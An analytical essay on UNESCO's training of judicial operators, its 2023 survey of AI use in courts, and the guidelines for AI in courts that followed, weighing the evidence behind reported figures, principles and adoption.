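Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) reports that the Judges' Initiative has trained over 36,000 judicial operators in 160 countries. This figure covers the whole initiative, including its years of work on freedom of expression. The article also says the initiative helped shape and review UNESCO's guidelines for courts, but UNESCO did not consult 36,000 people about them.

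"Trained" may also be too strong. The toolkit's foreword gives an earlier total of over 34,800 people "involved" in the initiative. Apeejay News reports that 35,000 people took part in "training or surveys", which suggests that filling in a questionnaire might be enough to count.

Apeejay News also puts attendance at AI-specific training at about 8,000, without giving a source. Media Rights Agenda's *Over 8,000 Enrolled in the UNESCO-Oxford Massive Open Online Course* (2023) gives almost the same figure for the course on freedom of expression, so someone may have confused the two. If the AI figure is right, most of these people probably took the first online course, because the initiative's overall total rose by only about 1,200 between the toolkit's draft and late 2025, the period in which UNESCO held the workshops.

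### Measuring whether the training works

Attendance does not show what judges learned. The toolkit's model course awards 30% of the grade for participation and 70% for quizzes of six questions each. A quiz can show that a judge knows what automation bias is, but not that she resists it when a case file includes a risk score. In a footnote, Stankovich and colleagues set a higher standard. They want evaluations to cover any improvement in respect for human rights that can plausibly be attributed to the training, whether in individuals, their institutions or society.

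A good study would randomly assign judges to take the course now or later. Some months after the first group finished, both groups would receive the same mock case files. One file might contain a risk score from a tool that its developer had tested only in another country. The researchers would record how many judges noticed the problem, asked for the missing evidence or gave the score less weight. Other files should contain sound evidence, because a judge who has learned to distrust every algorithm might exclude a reliable DNA match.

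If training raised the share of judges who spotted a flaw from 40% to 60%, a study would need roughly 100 judges in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. The Bangkok workshop was too small for this, but the 2026 online course could easily supply enough participants. Researchers could also read the judges' real decisions a year later to see whether they ordered disclosure more often or explained why they trusted a system's output. But many judges may not hear a case where AI is central within a year, so the mock files would have to provide most of the evidence.

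## The survey of AI use in courts and the guidelines that followed

While UNESCO was building its courses, people in the justice system were already trying out chatbots. In late 2023 UNESCO surveyed them about this, then drew on their answers to write guidelines for courts.

Juan David Gutiérrez, a public policy scholar at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, helped design and run the survey. UNESCO's programme page for the May 2024 launch of the results, *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), reports over 500 respondents from 96 countries. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters (2026) give the exact number as 563 in *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations*, a study they wrote for DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security and justice.

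| What respondents reported in late 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Were familiar with AI | 93% |
| Had used AI tools for work | 44% |
| Said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI | 9% |
| Had no guidelines or rules on using AI at work | 73% |
| Had never had any training on AI | 86% |
| Wanted mandatory rules on AI in the justice sector | about 75% |
| AI users who got access through their organisation | 16% |
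| AI users who relied on free versions | 71% |

The 44% is the share of all respondents, including prosecutors, lawyers and court staff as well as judges, who had used AI, some of them only a few times. About one in ten used it every day. The figure does not refer only to ChatGPT, as Walsh and de Klerk Wolters write in their introduction. According to the launch transcript in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), a panellist put the share who used chatbots at 41%, and Gutiérrez said the most common answer was that respondents did not use them for work.

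The 9% figure covers only what organisations provided. A judge whose court offered nothing could still have taken a university course. Since 86% had never had any training, up to 14% may have had some.

Sibal, who moderated the launch, said the findings showed that judicial operators were "increasingly using AI". A single survey cannot show a trend.

### Whether the sample can stand for the world's courts

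The survey averaged about six people per country, which is too few to describe any national judiciary. Gutiérrez did not explain at the launch how UNESCO had recruited them. The survey carried the name of the Judges' Initiative, so many respondents probably came from its network. People in that network are probably more likely than the average judge to use AI. Tawfik Jelassi, the head of Sibal's sector, said at the same event that close to 6,000 people had taken UNESCO's first online course on AI.

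A later industry survey also makes UNESCO's 44% for 2023 look high, though the two surveys may have asked different questions. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters cite research by the information company Thomson Reuters, which found that 26% of legal professionals in eight richer economies used generative AI in early 2025, up from 14% a year before.

The findings on training and rules are better supported. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) surveyed judicial officials in Colombia and found that 91% had no formal training in AI, close to the 86% in UNESCO's survey. Between 75% and 88% wanted mandatory rules for judicial officials. Some respondents had signed up for a course on AI, and Gutiérrez worked on both surveys, so the Colombian survey is not a fully independent check on UNESCO's.

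### From the draft to the final text

Gutiérrez also wrote the first draft of the guidelines. Twenty outside experts commented on it, including judges from Senegal and Spain. Another was Kalliopi Terzidou, a doctoral researcher in Luxembourg whose name sometimes appears beside Gutiérrez's in library listings. UNESCO published the third version for consultation in August 2024 as *Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024).

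The Spanish edition of the guidelines, *Directrices de la UNESCO para el uso de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Gutiérrez, 2024), names Sibal as one of two project managers and one of seven UNESCO reviewers, but not as an author. At the survey launch, he explained his interest in courts by saying that most countries have no law that governs AI directly, but judges can already use international human rights law to protect people from biased systems.

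The consultation drew comments from 92 individuals and organisations in 41 countries, as Gutiérrez reported in the Internet Governance Forum's *Award Event 109 Guidelines for the use of AI Systems* (2024). Judiciaries also sent joint comments. UNESCO had planned to publish the final text in November 2024 but launched it in London in December 2025.

### The principles

The draft has 13 principles, five of which concern which systems a court should adopt. A system should respect human rights, including fair procedure and data protection. It should serve a legitimate aim in a proportionate way, avoid harm, keep confidential information secure, and be accurate and reliable. Gutiérrez defines an accurate system as one that gives correct and useful results, and a reliable system as one that works properly across a range of inputs and situations. For example, a transcription tool that works well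 in the capital but fails on rural accents would not be reliable.

Three principles are about openness. Courts should tell people when and how they use AI. They should choose systems whose workings, training data and margin of error they can explain, and keep the records needed to audit those systems.

Four more principles concern human control of AI. Judges should understand what a tool can and cannot do, and should not rely on it alone for decisions that could harm someone's rights. They remain responsible for how they use it. Developers should design tools to extend judges' abilities, not to replace them. The last principle, multi-stakeholder governance, comes from UNESCO's earlier work. Under it, courts should consult the people a system will affect, including marginalised groups.

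The final text has 15 principles, including two that were not in the draft. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* does not identify the two additions. It highlights human oversight, transparency, auditability, information security and clear responsibility, which were all in the draft, so the core seems to have changed little. CADE also says that the guidelines give advice on AI systems from design and purchase to evaluation, and that countries can adapt the text to their own law.

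Saad, in *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts*, reads the final version as much stricter than the 2024 draft, which allowed tools that support decisions, subject to safeguards. Saad argues that UNESCO rejects any AI that "silently steers" a judge's reasoning, even if a person signs the judgment. This probably overstates the change, since Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) still lists support for judicial decision-making among the benefits that UNESCO sees in AI.

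### Separate advice for courts and for judges

Gutiérrez advises courts to assess how a system that supports decisions is likely to affect people's rights before they adopt it, and to open that assessment to public consultation. The court should find out from the developer how the system works and what its limits are, and the contract should require the developer to cooperate with audits. Once the system is running, the court should study its effects on different groups. If the system seems to be doing harm, the court should suspend it while it investigates. The court should also publish a register of its AI systems and update it at least once a year.

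Under the guidelines on generative AI, courts should label AI-assisted documents and record how staff used the tool. They should ban or restrict any chatbot whose provider trains its models on users' prompts or lets third parties read those prompts. They should also prohibit AI from issuing binding decisions on its own.

This is a lot to ask of courts that mostly had no guidelines, and the advice to individual judges allows for that. If a court has not assessed its tools, the guidelines advise judges to choose ones that the provider or outside experts have tested. Judges should also read the terms of use, disclose which tool and version they used, let the parties contest any decision that relied on it, and report the tool if it seems to malfunction.

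Some of the advice conflicts with how people in the survey used chatbots. They mostly searched for laws, cases and other information, but Gutiérrez considers general-purpose chatbots unreliable for this. Most users also used free versions, and he warns that the terms of most free services let the provider train its models on whatever users type.

### A judge, a long file and a chatbot

Suppose a judge has a 600-page file on an unfair dismissal, including the employee's medical records. She wants a chatbot to summarise it and then draft her ruling. Under the 2024 draft guidelines, she would proceed roughly as follows.

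She first checks whether her court allows the tool. If the court has no policy, she looks for a tool that someone has tested and reads its terms.

The draft tells judges not to put personal or confidential information into an external chatbot, so she cannot upload the medical records to a public service. Deleting the employee's name may not be enough, because the job title and dates could identify him. In practice, she must use a system that her court controls or give the chatbot only material without personal data.

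The draft permits summarising, provided that she checks the result against reliable sources. She can check each statement in a summary against the page it came from, but she can only notice an omission if she knows the file. The summary is therefore safer as a memory aid after she has read the file than as a substitute for reading it.

She may also use AI to help draft the ruling, but she may not rely on it entirely to decide the merits. The sensible order is to decide the case herself and then ask the AI to draft a limited part, such as the procedural history. She must check every fact and citation.

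Finally, she discloses her use of AI, though she remains responsible for all of the text. Under the draft, she should put AI-generated text in quotation marks and cite the tool. This works for a copied paragraph but much less well for one she has rewritten three times.

A Colombian ruling of April 2024 shows why disclosing the use of AI is not enough. *Response to call for inputs for the thematic report* (Camacho, 2025) describes how a criminal court in Pereira used ChatGPT to convert the blood alcohol level of a person killed by a vehicle into glasses of wine, beer or aguardiente. The court used the answer to explore whether the victim had been at fault. It disclosed the chatbot in a footnote but copied the answer word for word and consulted no expert.

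Gutiérrez's warning that chatbots are unsuitable for mathematics is out of date, since current models are far better at it. Invented case law remains a problem. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters report disciplinary cases in Italy against judges accused of citing fictional precedents.

### Objections to AI in judging

The Egyptian judge Adel Maged argues that a criminal verdict must rest on the judge's personal conviction. Where this principle applies, a judge weighs the evidence freely and may convict only if she is herself convinced of the defendant's guilt, so even a very accurate prediction of guilt could not replace her judgment. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, considers access to a human judge essential, according to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*.

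UNESCO can reply that its guidelines leave the decision to the judge, but a judge forms her conviction from what she reads. If a summary omits a witness's retraction, she may be sincerely convinced and wrong. Maged's principle is therefore a good reason to keep chatbots from summarising evidence in criminal trials, which the draft does not rule out. It is a much weaker reason to object to AI that schedules hearings or translates judgments.

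Countries differ widely in the role they give AI in judicial work. In September 2025, Italy passed a law that allows only judges to analyse evidence and interpret legislation. In Shanghai, police, prosecutors and judges must use an AI system for many criminal cases. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters report fears that the system discourages judges from rejecting its recommendations, because it takes account of how far their judgments deviate.

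Lucía Camacho of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, objects to the secrecy around AI in justice systems. Her organisation has documented AI use by judges and prosecutors in six countries, but it could not find the agreements under which institutions in Brazil and Colombia licensed software from IBM, OpenAI and another company. In Colombia, IBM keeps a copy of the attorney general's case database, and it is unclear what will happen to the copy when the contract ends. Brazil's Supreme Court does not tell appellants that its VICTOR system has sorted their cases. Researchers have found that the system produces imprecise summaries.

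Gutiérrez recommends a public register and audit clauses, which would address much of this, but a court that prefers secrecy can ignore them. Journalists and civil society groups revealed most of Camacho's cases, so the cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The guidelines are not binding, although most respondents to UNESCO's survey wanted mandatory rules. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classifies AI systems that help judges research or apply the law as high-risk and places legal duties on their suppliers and users. UNESCO cannot impose such duties, but a supreme court or judicial council can turn the guidelines into rules for its own judges.

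### Did AI raise case processing in Argentina by nearly 300%?

Supporters of AI in courts often point to large gains in speed. One claim is that AI tools raised case processing in Argentina by nearly 300%, which would mean handling almost four times as many cases.

The 300% claim probably refers to Prometea, a system that the Buenos Aires city public prosecution service adopted in 2017. According to Camacho, its developers reported that it automated at least 57% of the repetitive work in preparing rulings and cut some tasks from 90 minutes to about one minute. No independent party has audited these figures, and neither measures how many cases the office completed. The 300% claim is therefore unverified, and if it refers to Prometea, it applies to one city's prosecutors, not Argentina's courts. The office switched to ChatGPT in 2024.

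Walsh and de Klerk Wolters cite a more modest gain that is easier to believe. In a 2025 study of courts in Ecuador, the average time to process a case fell from over 70 days to under 50 after the courts introduced AI tools.

### Courts in conflict-affected countries

Sibal discussed courts in fragile and conflict-affected countries in DCAF's *Can AI be beneficial to justice systems in countries in conflict?* (2026), a June podcast interview. He was fairly optimistic about what AI could do, but more worried about how courts were adopting it. He described "a lot of pilots everywhere without any form of governance". Companies often offer courts free tools, he said, and courts accept without asking who controls the data and the algorithm. He saw this as a threat to judicial independence, and complained that judges tend to leave such questions to the IT department.

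He wants courts to start with a strategy that covers their data, computing power and training. A committee would then oversee the strategy, write detailed guidelines and answer questions when something goes wrong.

The DCAF study, published the same month, draws on more than 30 interviews. It supports much of what Sibal said, but its authors thank him for his help, so it is not independent confirmation. Its evidence also complicates his account in several places.

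Sibal argued that courts build trust by being open about their use of AI. The study does not settle whether they do. It cites an American experiment in which 1,800 people read about fictional judges and rated those who consulted AI as less legitimate than those who relied on their own expertise. Disclosure could therefore lower trust, at least at first. Courts still have a reason to disclose their use of AI, since defendants cannot challenge a tool they don't know about.

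His proposal to begin with a strategy also assumes that institutions decide when people start using AI. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters find that individuals often decide for themselves, a practice they call "shadow AI", and that this happens even in Afghanistan's justice sector. They recommend writing guidelines for this informal use while courts gradually introduce official systems. This seems more realistic for a country at war, where a committee might take years to form. Courts could first issue a one-page rule against putting witnesses' names into public chatbots.

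In Sibal's main example, a Colombian judge had to rule on reparations after the civil war, a subject outside his expertise, and used generative AI to learn about it quickly. The 2024 draft of the guidelines Sibal helped to produce advises against exactly this, because people cannot judge the quality of answers in a field they do not know. The judge may have checked what he learned against the law and earlier rulings, but Sibal did not say so.

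The study's evidence on speed comes mostly from pilots, many of them in stable countries. Few researchers have asked whether the people who bring cases benefit. Sibal acknowledged that many courts still work on paper. An AI system for sorting cases is of little use to those courts until their files are digitised.

### Which courts have used the guidelines

Paraguay is the clearest documented case of a court giving UNESCO's advice force within its own system. Its Supreme Court adopted an AI policy with UNESCO's support, as Digital Watch reports in *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The policy is in line with UNESCO's guidelines. It limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when a tool influences proceedings.

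There is little evidence from outside Paraguay. Saad writes that courts, including constitutional courts, already cite the guidelines, but names none. Eliamani Laltaika, a Tanzanian judge, said in December 2024 that UNESCO had given judiciaries "a platform to start from" and hoped that they could adapt the text, which shows interest but is not yet a policy.

Similar rules elsewhere do not necessarily come from UNESCO. Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges use AI for support but leaves them responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Gutiérrez had already listed Brazilian guidance from 2020 among the existing models, so Brazil had some influence on UNESCO. His outside experts also included a consultant who worked on digital rules for Colombia's judicial council.

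European courts can also use the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted at a meeting on 4 and 5 December 2025, the same week that UNESCO launched its own guidelines.
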